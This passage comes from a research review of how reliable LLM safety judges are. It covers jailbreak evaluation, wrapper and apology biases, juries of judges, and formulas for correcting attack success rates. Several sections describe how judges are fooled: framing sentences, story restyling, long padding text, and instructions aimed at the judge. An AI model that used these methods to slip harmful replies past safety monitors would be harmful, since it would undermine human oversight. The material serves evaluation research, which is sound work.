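Flip rates also varied by subject. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 46 percent for disinformation and 44 percent for sexual content, but none of its 17 correct verdicts on malware and hacking flipped. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a framing sentence blends into prose but stands out against code. Their figures only partly support this, because verdicts on economic harm and government decision-making flipped just 6 and 5 percent of the time, and those replies are presumably prose too. Some of the variation is probably due to chance, since there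 were so few replies per subject.

### Human checks on the flips

The benchmark's labels came from a classifier, so a flipped verdict might reflect a wrong label. To check, two people labelled 145 replies, including 100 whose verdicts had flipped, and confirmed that the judge was wrong in 90 of those 100. The benchmark had labelled the other 10 as refusals, but the person labelling each one found usable harmful content in it, often because the chatbot had refused in character and then complied.

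The 90 percent figure needs to be broken down, because 51 of the 100 flips came from the program that looks for refusal phrases, which was already known to make mistakes. The 44 flips in which a wrapper made a harmful reply sound safe are more informative, and people confirmed all of them.

One of the two annotators was an author of the study. The other, a student in the same lab, didn't know the hypothesis and labelled 40 of the items. They agreed very closely on harmfulness (kappa 0.95), so the author's involvement probably had little effect on the labels.

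The phrase-matching program probably works differently from its description, which is another reason to set its 51 flips aside. It had scored 287 refusals correctly, but it labeled all of them unsafe when a wrapper announcing an answer was added. Putting a refusal in front of harmful text should fool a program that looks for refusals, yet the reported flip rate for that wrapper is zero.

### Telling the judge to grade only the content

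GPT-4o-mini's flip rate fell from 19.9 to 1.7 percent when the researchers replaced the general grading prompt with the content-only one. They modelled the content-only prompt on StrongREJECT, a benchmark for attacks on chatbots. In it, they instructed the judge to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and decide only whether the reply contains specific harmful content that someone could act on. The model and the replies stayed the same, so the prompt must have caused the improvement.

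The improvement apparently did not reduce accuracy. The published counts imply that, with either prompt, GPT-4o-mini correctly labelled at least 286 of the 300 original harmful replies and roughly 260 of the 300 original refusals.

It is less clear which part of the new prompt helped. The general prompt already included instructions to grade content rather than tone, and to treat a reply as unsafe if it begins by refusing but then supplies the details. But it opened with a separate question about whether the reply refuses, which may have drawn the judge's attention to the refusal it was supposed to discount. The content-only prompt is shorter and gives the judge fewer things to weigh.

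Rewording a judge's prompt can also change its results. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) used one Claude Sonnet model as the judge and gave it 12 versions of a grading prompt. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies that it classified as harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent. Changing only the prompt's wording, not its structure, moved the harmful share by an average of 10.8 percentage points across the six chatbots tested. Zhou and colleagues compared only one prompt of each type, so their tenfold reduction may not hold for another content-only prompt or another model.

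A developer should still try such a prompt first, because it takes almost no effort. They should then run the wrappers again to check whether it worked, because GPT-4 misjudged replies in the counselling study despite a clear instruction.

### An unstable ranking of chatbots

Zhou and colleagues also ranked the four chatbots by the share of their replies that each judge labelled unsafe. Each chatbot was ranked safest by at least one judge. GPT-4o-mini ranked Vicuna safest with the general prompt and least safe with the content-only prompt.

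The researchers used a bootstrap to see how much of this was luck. They recalculated the ranking 2,000 times, each time using replies drawn at random from the set, with repeats allowed. The chatbot ranked safest kept its place in only 39 to 85 percent of the draws for six of the seven language-model judges, and in 98 percent for the seventh, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The wrappers also changed the order, but the ranking was too unstable even without them to attribute those changes to the wrappers.

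The set could hardly have produced a meaningful ranking, because it contains 75 harmful replies from each chatbot, making all four equally unsafe by the benchmark's labels. With the general prompt, GPT-4o-mini caught all 75 from GPT-3.5, 74 from GPT-4, 72 from Llama-2 and 70 from Vicuna. Vicuna therefore ranked as the safest only because the judge missed five of its harmful replies. Testing whether wrappers can reverse a real ranking would require replies from chatbots that differ in safety.

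### An apology in two kinds of comparison

Other safety judges compare two replies and choose the safer one. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 models in this role, from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families. Specialist annotators wrote 576 prompts about child sexual abuse, other sexual content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Chatbots' replies to these prompts formed 2,303 pairs, and for each pair the judge could answer A, B or "tie".

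The researchers added an apology, a fake source or a closing offer of further help to a reply, rephrased it at greater length, or swapped the order of the two replies. They measured the effect of these five kinds of change in two ways.

In tie detection, the judge compares a reply with an altered copy, and the right answer is always a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the altered copy minus the share in which it prefers the original, so a judge that picks each version equally often scores 0, the same as one that always declares a tie.

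In the win-rate shift test, the judge compares replies from two chatbots. The researchers make the same change to every reply from one of them and measure how much its win rate shifts. They repeat this with the other chatbot and average the two results.

| Judge | Apology: tie detection | Apology: win-rate shift | Agreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | 68% |
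| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 12 | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 71% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | 70% |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | 68% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 62% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 62% |

In tie detection, where the two replies differed only in an apology, GPT-4 Turbo almost always preferred the one that had it. Yet the same apology moved a chatbot's win rate by only 15 points. A slight preference for apologies can explain both results, because it decides every pair of otherwise identical replies but changes the verdict on two different replies only when the judge would otherwise rate them nearly equal.

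Suppose the judge implicitly gives each reply a safety score, and the differences between two chatbots' scores are spread evenly from −5 to +5. If an apology adds 1.5 points to one chatbot's replies, it changes the winner only where that chatbot was behind by less than 1.5, which is 15 percent of the pairs (1.5/10). When the judge compares a reply with the same reply plus an apology, the scores are otherwise equal, so the version with the apology wins every time.

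The smaller number is the better guide to how much an apology changes a published comparison. At 15 points, the effect is still large, since two versions of a chatbot often differ by less. It is also well above the judge's noise. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reran GPT-4 Turbo on the same pairs, it changed 5.7 percent of its votes, but the changes nearly cancelled out and the win rates moved by no more than a point.

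Apologies would distort the results less if every chatbot apologised equally often. The 15-point shift comes from an extreme case, in which one chatbot always apologises before complying and the other replies as usual. Reply order had even larger effects. It shifted Claude 3 Haiku's results by 29 points in favour of the second reply, though a developer can cancel most of that by showing each pair in both orders.

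Wherever the fake source had a clear effect, it unexpectedly made judgments of the reply less favorable. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant leave the reason open. For misinformation, the less favorable judgments may have been justified, because a false conspiracy theory with an invented reference is arguably more harmful than one without. But misinformation accounts for only 131 of the 2,303 pairs, so the added harm can't explain the whole effect.

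Extra length changed the win rates by at most 2 points. The judge's prompt may have helped it detect ties, because it contained a worked example in which a reply and its longer paraphrase count as a tie. But *Reliability without Validity* (2026) also found almost no preference for length when it tested 21 newer judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on general questions.

Agreement with people predicted robustness poorly here too. Llama 3 70B agreed with the annotators most often, yet it strongly favoured the apology in tie detection. Command R Plus was nearly immune to the apology but had the joint-lowest agreement. It may choose "tie" more readily, which would raise its score in tie detection and lower its agreement on ordinary pairs. Both researchers work at Cohere, which makes the Command R models, though the smaller Command R did badly in their tests.

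### Juries of several models

If judges have different biases, a majority vote might cancel them out. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried three such juries. One contained the larger model from each family and another the smaller ones. For the third, they picked judges whose strengths and biases seemed likely to balance: Command R Plus for its robustness, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B for their agreement with people and their opposite preferences about order.

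The hand-picked jury was the most robust of the three and did better than typical single judges. All three juries agreed with people about as often as the best single judge (70 to 71 percent). But the hand-picked jury still favoured apologies and was affected by the order of the replies.

The individual results explain why. Command R Plus nearly always chose the copy without the apology, so the altered copy could win a vote only when both of the other models chose it. Llama 3 70B preferred the altered copy by 66 points and Claude 3 Sonnet by 46. If those figures are close to how often each model chose the apology, both chose it in 12 to 46 percent of pairs, or about 30 percent if their choices were independent. Voting removes a bias only when most members don't share it, and nearly all of these judges favored apologies.

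The result may also overstate how good the jury is, because the researchers chose its members by their performance on the same data they then used to test it. A fairer test would use one set of pairs to choose the members and another to test the jury.

Judges share many of their ordinary errors as well. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial safety judge that outputs only a probability. Of 267 human-labelled harmful replies, Jev confidently passed 30 as safe. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of those 30 when it was allowed to skip the same share of uncertain cases. If the two judges' errors were independent, the overlap would have been about 3. A jury can't correct mistakes that most of its members share, and ensembles have also failed on red-teaming data.

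### Rewriting the whole reply

Chatbots differ in how they write. Eiras and colleagues had a language model, Mistral Nemo, rewrite 100 JailbreakBench replies, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news and stories, with instructions to keep the meaning. The model might still lose some of the content, so the researchers had people label the new versions without seeing the old labels. The new labels matched the old ones for all of the bullet-point and story versions and 99 percent of the news versions.

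Four open classifiers then judged the replies. Bullet points made little difference, but the stories caused trouble. Converted from rates into numbers of replies, the results were:

| Judge | Harmful replies missed, original | Harmful replies missed, story | Safe replies flagged, original | Safe replies flagged, story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench classifier | 6 of 50 | 18 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
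| ShieldGemma | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| WildGuard | 1 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 9 of 50 |

The HarmBench classifier's false negative rate rose from 0.12 to 0.36. That increase is too large to attribute to chance, though chance could explain WildGuard's five extra misses. Three of the judges also flagged fewer safe replies when the replies were written as stories, while Llama Guard 3 flagged slightly more. The story format seems to have made those three judges less likely to label any reply unsafe, whether or not it was harmful.

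This test is less tightly controlled than the one with wrappers. A story can surround a list of steps with description that makes them harder to use, and a yes-or-no label doesn't capture that difference, so some of the judges' leniency might be justified. But the restyled replies are more realistic, because a chatbot may well answer in story form when a user asks for one, even if nobody is trying to deceive the judge.

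Eiras and colleagues also added long stretches of harmless text to the replies. This raised false negative rates much further for some judges. In the worst case, WildGuard, which had been the most accurate of the four judges on the original replies, missed every harmful reply. Adding text that gives instructions to the judge had little effect on these four but badly misled a general-purpose judge.

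### Newer and larger judges

Zhou and colleagues used small and mid-range models as judges, and the models in the two 2025 studies are now old. Few tests have used stronger judges, and none repeats the wrapper experiment in full.

The closest test comes from Lee and colleagues (November 2026), who made 801 altered replies by adding an opinion, an appeal to authority or a claim of safety to the end of harmful replies. At most 1.7 percent of Jev's "unsafe" verdicts changed, and none of the verdicts that changed had been confident ones. The question given to Jev includes an instruction to judge the content and ignore what a reply claims about its own safety, so the result is consistent with the success of the content-only prompt. But the additions may have been mild, since the one wrapper that Zhou and colleagues put after the harmful replies didn't change any judge's correct verdicts.

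Lee and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5 ten unaltered replies that Jev had confidently passed and a human had labelled harmful. The two models flagged only one. This could mean that even frontier judges overlook some undisguised harm, but none of the ten was judged harmful by both annotators, so the models may have been right.

Dev and colleagues tested judges on two safety benchmarks and found that they mostly kept their verdicts when a model changed the wording, layout or length of the replies. That is encouraging, but a judge that succeeds on all ten replies in one of these small tests could still fail on as many as a quarter of such replies in general.

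Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, used the same paired logic but changed the grading policy and left the material alone. The judges read records of AI agents at work and decided whether the agent had followed a safety policy. Three annotators certified that the reworded policies meant the same as the original. The researchers then subtracted the rate at which verdicts change when the judge sees an identical prompt again:

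excess flip rate = flip rate after rewording − flip rate on repetition.

For the small judges, rewording the policy changed more verdicts than repetition did, with an excess of 1.1 to 7.6 percent. For GPT-5.6-sol the excess was −0.8 percent, so rewording changed no more verdicts than repetition. Making the policy more lenient did change 59 percent of GPT-5.6-sol's verdicts, all from "unsafe" to "safe", so the model was not ignoring the policy.

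Weng and colleagues nevertheless rate GPT-5.6-sol as "fragile", partly because 31 percent of its flips occurred on clear cases with an equivalent policy. That seems harsh, because if rewording causes no more flips than repetition, those flips are probably noise too. The noise itself is the larger concern. GPT-5.6-sol changed its verdict in 6.3 percent of repeated readings, equivalent to a noise floor of about 9.5 percent on the three-reading measure that Zhou and colleagues used. GPT-4o-mini's floor on that measure was 0.5 percent, although many of the agent records were ambiguous by design and the JailbreakBench replies were mostly clear.

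Other frontier models are also inconsistent judges of hard cases. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on safety and other tasks, using items likely to leave a judge uncertain. The models changed 2 to 9 percent of their verdicts after alterations that carried no information, and far more when someone disputed the verdict. A wrapper test on such a judge needs a baseline for how often its verdicts vary anyway, even more than the original test did, or ordinary variation will look like an effect of style.

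Newer models are not clearly less biased in general. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on twelve bias tests that were not specific to safety. The median judge changed 9.7% of its verdicts beyond what chance would explain, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o and 14.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The sentiment of an answer affected the verdicts of all five judges.

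Each judge has its own weaknesses, so developers can learn little about their own judge from another judge's results. Zhou and colleagues have released their wrappers and code, and they recommend that developers run them on the replies they are about to score and publish the flip rate beside the safety score. If a wrapper flips none of 300 correct verdicts, its true flip rate is probably below 1 percent.

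## Checking safety judges against human labels on red-teaming data

A chatbot's replies under attack have no originals to be compared with, so researchers check safety judges' verdicts on them against human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a poster at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that four well-known safety judges did only slightly better than chance when checked against 6,642 human labels. But the labelled replies were an unusual selection, and the judges are probably much more accurate across the full range of replies a chatbot gives under attack.

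### The replies and the labels

The researchers drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests, and used them to attack four open-weight chatbots: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 32B, and a small and a large version of Gemma 3. They used five types of attack. The baseline repeats the plain request. Two others automatically optimise the prompt, one of them guided by a judge's scores. A fourth samples up to 10,000 replies to slightly varied copies of the request. In the fifth, a second language model keeps rewriting the request.

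Human labellers saw the original request and the chatbot's reply. They rated the reply from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 (partial compliance with heavy caveats) or higher counted as harmful. The ratings were based on whether the chatbot attempted to comply, so malicious code counted as harmful even if it wouldn't run.

The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves, and workers hired through the company Labelbox labelled the other 4,272 after passing a ten-question quiz. The researchers reviewed 90 assignments and agreed with 95 percent of the verdicts. Label errors at that rate would lower a perfect judge's measured accuracy by about five points, so they can't explain accuracy near 50 percent.

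People rated 1,437 replies harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper gives these shares as 78 and 22 percent, but the percentages are swapped, since 1,437 of 6,642 is 22 percent. The counts must be correct, because the paper also reports that ratings became rarer at each step from 1 to 5, which would be impossible if 78 percent of the replies were rated 3 or more.

### Accuracy near 50 percent

For the main comparison, the researchers cut the data to 2,746 replies, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each combination of chatbot and attack. Random guessing would be about 50 percent accurate on this set. The judges were Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. Their average accuracy was 57 percent according to the paper's text and 53 percent according to a figure caption.

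A judge that flagged every reply as unsafe would also score 50 percent here, and a developer could fix it by raising the cutoff for flagging a reply. To check whether the cutoff was the problem, the researchers calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen harmful reply a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff, and it ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. For JailJudge on Llama's replies, it was between 0.48 and 0.64 depending on the attack. These scores hardly separate harmful replies from harmless ones, so no cutoff would make the judge reliable.

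*A Coin Flip for Safety* attributes the judges' failure to distribution shifts in the attack, the chatbot and the subject matter, and accuracy did vary with all three. Replies from the smaller chatbots were slightly harder to judge, and accuracy differed considerably between individual requests.

The shifts also seem to interact, though the evidence for this is weak. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on replies to plain, repeated requests ranged from 45 percent for Llama to 58 percent for the larger Gemma. But the balanced set has only about 137 replies for each of its 20 combinations of chatbot and attack, so each accuracy has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. A 13-point gap between two combinations picked out of 20 could be largely due to chance. With so few replies, the AUROC of 0.48 is also indistinguishable from 0.5, although 0.64 probably reflects a real but weak ability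 to tell the replies apart.

A judge whose errors depend on the chatbot can make two equally safe chatbots look different. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, therefore advise researchers to report a judge's performance separately for each chatbot and each attack. They cite an earlier report that judges often mistook one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for compliance but rarely made this mistake with other chatbots. Estimating accuracy to within 5 points takes about 400 labelled replies for each combination of chatbot and attack, so 20 combinations would need 8,000, more than even this audit had.

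### Only replies that another judge had flagged

The researchers first ran a judge from the StrongREJECT benchmark, which is not one of the four they were testing. To limit costs, they had people label only the replies that this judge scored as harmful, rather than a random sample. Most attacks fail, and the sampling attack alone can produce thousands of plain refusals to a single request.

The filter removes nearly all the easy cases. An outright refusal such as "I can't help with that" rarely gets flagged, so the labelled set contains few of the replies that the four judges would have found simplest. The harmless replies that remain are ones that had already fooled a judge. In this invented example, the filter flags 1,000 of 10,000 replies:

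| | Replies | Correct verdicts by a second judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged by the filter | 1,000 | 550 (55%) |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 8,820 (98%) |
| All | 10,000 | 9,370 (94%) |

An audit of only the flagged replies would find this judge right about half the time, although it is right 94 percent of the time overall. The audit can't be used to estimate overall accuracy because it has no human labels for unflagged replies. Labelling a few hundred randomly chosen unflagged replies as well would be enough for an estimate.

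The claim that judges perform "on average only slightly better than a random coin-flip" in adversarial evaluations is therefore too broad. The audit tested whether a second judge can identify the first judge's mistakes, and these four judges mostly couldn't. They probably rely on some of the same cues as StrongREJECT, and the filter leaves few replies on which those cues still help. The failure is useful to know about because running a second classifier over the flagged replies is an obvious way to reduce how many people have to read.

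The filter also limits what the researchers can conclude about the attacks. They found that replies did not become more harmful as an attack progressed, and suggest that optimisation mainly overcomes refusals. But they labelled only flagged replies, and acknowledge that even the early ones were therefore mostly not refusals. An attack could turn a hundred refusals into a hundred harmful replies without any increase in harm appearing in these data, if the few early replies that passed the filter were equally harmful.

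Different definitions of harm surely explain some of the disagreements between the judges and the people, because each purpose-built classifier follows its own policy. But they don't explain the many false alarms well. The people used a broad standard that counted partial compliance and advice that wouldn't work as harmful, and they still found 78 percent of the flagged replies harmless.

### Asking many times and keeping what gets flagged

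The filtered sample is well suited to measuring the StrongREJECT judge's precision. On this mix of attacks, only 22 percent of the replies the judge flagged were harmful.

Low precision distorts results most when researchers sample many replies to a request and count the attack as successful if the judge flags any of them. Each extra reply adds another chance of a false alarm. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of a judge that flags 1 percent of harmless replies. With 50 replies per request and independent errors, 39.5 percent of requests (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) would count as successful attacks even if the chatbot never complied.

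Their own experiment shows how much repetition can affect the results. They sent 50 harmful requests, without any attack, to Llama 2 7B, an old and small chatbot. With one reply per request, none of their three evaluators reported any success. With 100 replies per request, a program that looks for refusal phrases reported success on 100 percent of the requests, a trained classifier on 80 percent, and Qwen3 30B with StrongREJECT's instructions on 50 percent. One of the researchers read the replies and put the figure at about 42 percent.

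That reading was informal and followed no written criteria, but it suggests that repetition produces both real and false successes. A chatbot that refuses a request once may comply on a later attempt, so a developer needs to ask more than once. Some of the refusal-phrase program's errors came from incoherent replies that contained words from the request and no refusal.

Comparing an attack that gets many attempts with one that gets a single attempt is unfair, even with a perfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one method had 392 replies per request and the other had one. A request that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the first method could have scored higher without being any better.

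### Correcting the attack success rate

The audit proposes multiplying the reported attack success rate by the judge's precision. If a judge with a precision of 22 percent reports success on 90 percent of requests, the corrected rate is 0.90 × 0.22, or about 20 percent. In one plotted case, the sampling attack has the highest reported rate of all the attacks and the lowest corrected rate.

The correction suits a test that stops at the first flagged reply. When a judge has flagged several replies to the same request, the chance that at least one is harmful is higher:

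P(at least one harmful) = 1 − (1 − precision)^N,

where N is the number of flagged replies and each is assumed to be harmful or not independently of the others. At a precision of 0.22, the results are:

| Flagged replies to one request | Chance that at least one is harmful |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 22% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 92% |

The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. This helps, but it is optimistic to treat the flags as independent. Five flagged replies to one request come from the same chatbot on the same subject, so if the judge wrongly flagged one, it probably wrongly flagged the others for the same reason. If either all five are harmful or none is, the chance that at least one is harmful stays at 22 percent, the same as for a single flag. The true chance will usually lie between 22 percent and the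 71 percent that independence would give.

A more basic difficulty is that a judge's precision isn't fixed. If a chatbot never complies with a request and the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 1,000, it will flag about ten replies in 10,000 attempts. Going by the table, each flagged reply would have a 92 percent chance of being a real success, when the true chance is zero. The number of flags is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts, and precision has to be measured on replies to the same attack on the same chatbot. For a sampling attack, the safest course is to have people read the flagged replies, which takes far less work than reading all 10,000.

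The correction removes false successes, but it can't restore harmful replies that the judge missed, and the audit has no labels for replies that the filter passed as safe.

### When the judges agree

If different judges made different mistakes, their agreement would be a good sign. The researchers measured agreement with a score that they call Judge Concordance:

S = 1 − H(p), with H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

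where p is the share of judges that label a reply harmful. S is 1 if all four judges agree, about 0.19 if they split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly.

Each request's average score was not reliably related to the judges' accuracy on it. On several requests the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. Their averaged scores didn't clearly correlate with the human ratings either. Juries had partly helped in the apology tests, where their members were already much better than chance.

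Shared mistakes are only part of the reason. Voting also does almost nothing for judges close to chance, though it helps judges that are already good. If three judges are each right 55 percent of the time and their errors are completely independent, their majority is right only 57 percent of the time. If each is right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right 97 percent of the time. A developer could still use the concordance score to find requests that divide the judges and send those to people first.

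### ReliableBench and JudgeStressTest

ReliableBench, one of two data sets the researchers made from their labels, keeps the 41 of 100 requests on which the judges did best. The judges average 70 percent accuracy on these, and the researchers suggest using them for safety tests in which people can't check the verdicts.

Some of that improvement is luck, because the researchers picked the requests by accuracy and reported the accuracy on the same labels. If they used the balanced set, each request had about 27 replies on average, so its accuracy could vary by several points by chance. Picking the best 41 would then raise the average by perhaps 5 points even if every request were equally hard. The improvement was 13 or 17 points, depending on which baseline is correct, so most of it is probably real.

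A bigger drawback is that ReliableBench leaves out requests that are difficult for judges. The researchers warn that safety tests may already favour kinds of harm that are easy to recognise, and this selection strengthens that bias. A chatbot could do well on ReliableBench and still write persuasive propaganda. A judge that is wrong on three replies in ten is hardly reliable, although these are again replies that had already passed the filter.

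JudgeStressTest contains 971 replies on which at most one of the four judges matched the human label, and developers can use it to test new judges. Selecting replies this way always includes some that the judges got wrong by chance. If all four judges chose their labels by coin flip, at most one would be right on an average of 5 replies in 16, or about 31 percent.

To check that the replies are hard in general, the researchers held out each judge in turn and selected replies using only the other three. If the judges' errors were independent, the held-out judge would be about as accurate on those replies as on any others. It was far less accurate, which shows that the judges share mistakes. Two of the judges, for example, had overall accuracies of 51 and 59 percent, but accuracies were as low as 17 percent on replies that the other three had all got wrong.

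This way of choosing the replies makes scores on JudgeStressTest easy to misread. A new judge that guessed at random would score 50 percent, well above all four judges used to build the test. A developer should therefore compare a new judge's score with 50 percent and also test the judge on ordinary replies.

### A 2026 evaluator on 859 replies

The four judges in the audit all date from 2024. A more recent check comes from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator made of several language models. It first looks for a refusal and decodes any disguised text, then separately rates whether the reply treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether the reply gives practical help. For most kinds of harm, the evaluator classifies a reply as unsafe if it gets the top rating on either scale.

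People labelled 859 replies from 12 chatbots to 10 attacks to calibrate the evaluator. It passed 16.4 percent of the unsafe replies as safe and flagged 37.9 percent of the safe ones as unsafe. On a balanced set, those rates would give an accuracy of about 73 percent. That is well above the results in the coin-flip audit, but the judge, the attacks and the selection of replies all differ, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from a better judge.

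The 73 percent may be slightly too high, because Maple and colleagues used the same labels to choose this evaluator from several candidates. The labels also have a weakness. Nine people labelled a first batch of 40 replies and agreed closely on the final verdict (0.88), but less on the two separate ratings (0.54 and 0.63). Only one person labelled each of the remaining 819 replies.

These error rates don't carry over even to the benchmark the evaluator was built for. Under attack, the evaluator labelled 18.65 percent of the benchmark's replies unsafe. At the measured false positive rate of 37.9 percent, it would have labelled at least that share unsafe, even if every reply was safe. Its false positive rate on the benchmark must therefore be below 19 percent. The calibration replies were presumably harder, and the labels varied more with the chatbot that wrote the reply than with the person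 labelling it. Maple and colleagues plan to draw the next set of labelled replies from a wider range of chatbots.

### Three frontier models as judges

Neither check covers long conversations, in which an attacker can keep trying. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used an automated attacker to pursue five harmful goals against each of the leading models of early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds each. The same three models then scored each of about 112 replies as 1 (hard refusal), 2 (soft refusal), 3 (partial help), 4 (detailed help) or 5 (full compliance). An attack counted as successful if at least two judges gave a 4 or 5.

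The judges disagreed mostly about whether a refusal was hard or soft. In one case, GPT-5.2 declined a request, and two judges scored the reply 1, while Gemini scored it 2 on the grounds that it acknowledged the topic. A disagreement like this doesn't change a safe-or-unsafe verdict. In all four conversations where the attack succeeded, all three judges gave a 4 or 5. But Owiredu-Ashley mentions several other rounds in which a single judge's score would have led to a different verdict from the panel's.

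No person labelled the replies in ADVERSA, so it measures agreement between judges, not accuracy. The judges in the coin-flip audit were sometimes unanimous and wrong, and ADVERSA does not rule out the same problem in newer models. Each model also judged its own replies, but there are too few data to show whether it scored them more leniently.

The judges received the attacker's goal and the chatbot's current reply, but not the rest of the conversation. This prevents a judge from penalizing the chatbot for something the user wrote, as GPT-4 appeared to do in the counselling study, but it also removes information the judge may need. A reply such as "Yes, but use the second one and double the amount" could be harmless or dangerous depending on what came before. A chatbot could also give harmful instructions in small pieces, none of which would score a 4. Showing the judge the chatbot's earlier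 replies, without the user's messages, would solve part of this problem.

Owiredu-Ashley stresses how small the study is. Each combination of goal and chatbot had only one conversation, and replies within a conversation resemble one another, so the 112 replies provide much less information than 112 separate tests would. Four successes in 15 conversations are compatible with a true success rate of about 8 to 55 percent. Four unanimous verdicts are equally weak evidence of agreement, because judges who split on half of all successful attacks would still agree on four in a row about 6 percent of the time.

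## What evaluator errors do to reported safety rates

Developers usually report the result of a safety test as a single number, the share of replies that the judge labelled unsafe. That share depends on the judge's error rates as well as on the chatbot. If adversarial material changes the error rates, the share can rise or fall even when the chatbot's behaviour stays the same.

### From the true rate to the measured rate

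Let p be the true share of unsafe replies. The judge flags most of these and, by mistake, some of the safe replies too. The measured rate, r, is the sum of the two:

r = (1 − FNR) × p + FPR × (1 − p),

where FNR is the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate.

Eiras and colleagues measured both rates for Llama Guard 3 on 100 human-labelled replies, first as written and then with harmless text before and after each reply. The false negative rate rose from 0.04 to 0.28, and the false positive rate fell from 0.12 to 0.04. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 replies and 100 of them are unsafe, so that p is 10 percent:

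| | Replies as written | Harmless text added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe replies flagged | 96 of 100 | 72 of 100 |
| Safe replies flagged | 108 of 900 | 36 of 900 |
| Measured unsafe rate | 20.4% | 10.8% |

The added text nearly halves the measured rate, although all 100 harmful replies are still there.

The second figure is closer to the truth only because the judge's 28 misses and 36 false alarms nearly cancel. The judge even looks better on two common checks. It agrees with the human labels on 93.6 percent of the replies, up from 88.8 percent, and 67 percent of its flags are correct, up from 47 percent. Safe replies outnumber harmful ones nine to one here, so a small drop in the false positive rate outweighs a large rise in the miss rate. A judge that labelled everything safe would agree with the human labels 90 percent of the time. *Reliability without Validity* criticises plain percentage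 agreement for this reason.

### Correcting the measured rate

A developer who knows the error rates can solve the equation for p:

p = (r − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR).

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

For the replies as written, the formula gives (0.204 − 0.12)/0.84, which is the true 10 percent. But a developer who validated the judge on ordinary replies would use the same error rates for the altered ones and get (0.108 − 0.12)/0.84, or about −1.4 percent. The formula still works with the error rates for the altered replies, giving (0.108 − 0.04)/0.68, or 10 percent.

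A developer who gets a negative rate can at least tell that something is wrong. If the added text had raised the false negative rate but left the false positive rate at 0.12, the measured rate would have been 18 percent and the corrected one 7.1 percent, which is wrong but plausible. The fall in false positives was probably real, because all four judges in the study flagged fewer safe replies after the change. But it was only from 6 to 2 of 50 safe replies, which might be chance, so the hypothetical case could be the more realistic one. The rise in false negatives, from 2 to 14 of 50 unsafe replies, is too large to be chance.

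The measured rate of unsafe replies cannot always be corrected. With the same added text, WildGuard labelled every reply safe, so the measured rate would be zero for any chatbot, and the correction formula would divide by zero.

The correction also adds uncertainty, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

[r(1 − r)/n + p² × FNR(1 − FNR)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / (1 − FNR − FPR)²,

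where n is the number of replies in the test, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and safe replies that people labelled to measure the judge's errors. With 1,000 test replies and the 50 harmful and 50 safe replies that Eiras and colleagues used, the 95 percent interval around the corrected 10 percent runs from 0 to about 18 percent. Over 90 percent of the variance comes from the false positive rate. Labelling 500 safe replies instead of 50 would narrow the interval to about 6 to 15 percent. When harm is rare, most of the human labels should therefore go to safe replies, even though the harmful ones seem more important.

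Lee, Zeng and colleagues also show that the correction remains valid under one kind of distribution shift, where the share of harmful replies differs between the validation and test sets (for example, half and a tenth). The correction requires the judge's two error rates to be the same in both sets, which the researchers consider reasonable when the judge and its prompt don't change. In the Llama Guard example, neither changed, but the added text altered the error rates. The researchers acknowledge that length and style can affect a judge, and they discuss how to relax the assumption.

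### Two equally safe chatbots

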